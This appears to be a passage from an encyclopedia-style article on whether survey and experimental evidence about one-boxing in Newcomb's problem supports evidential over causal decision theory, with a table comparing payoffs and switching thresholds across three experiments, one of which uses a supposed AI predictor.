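If most people took one box, an evidential theorist might argue that they share her view of rational choice and that their agreement supports it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* sets out this argument but rejects the claim that most people one-box, because the results of its two surveys differed so much.

The step from one-boxing to EDT is also weak. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that people might one-box because they give some small credence to the idea that their choice affects the contents. As before, CDT then recommends one box if that credence is greater than K/M. The experiments differ widely in how much suspicion this requires:

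| Experiment | K and M | Accuracy at which EDT switches | Credence in influence at which CDT switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game-show surveys** | $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| **Shafir and Tversky** | 20 and 250 points | 0.54 | 8% |
| **Supposed AI predictor** | $1 and $3 | 0.667 | 33% |

A slight suspicion that one's choice might influence the prediction could explain all the one-boxing in the surveys. More than 40% of people also took one box against the AI, which a slight suspicion could not explain, because a follower of CDT would do this only if they thought the chance of influence was at least one in three. Some participants wrote as if they could still affect the outcome, but nobody measured how strongly they believed it.

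A more informative experiment would give each person a series of choices with different sums and levels of accuracy, and ask before each choice how likely the opaque box is to be full if she takes only that box and if she takes both. A follower of EDT would switch to taking one box when the difference between those two probabilities exceeded K/M. A follower of CDT who was certain that she had no influence on the prediction would always take both boxes. One who thought she might have some influence would switch to one box when K/M fell below the probability she assigned to having it, and the predictor's accuracy would affect her choice only if it raised that probability.

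Such an experiment could show which rule people use, but not whether they should use it. Even if most students accepted the dominance argument against studying for an exam, the argument would still be mistaken. Philosophers treat intuitions about cases as some evidence, as Nozick did when he gave weight to both theories. But an intuition is poor evidence for either theory if two more comprehension questions might reverse it.
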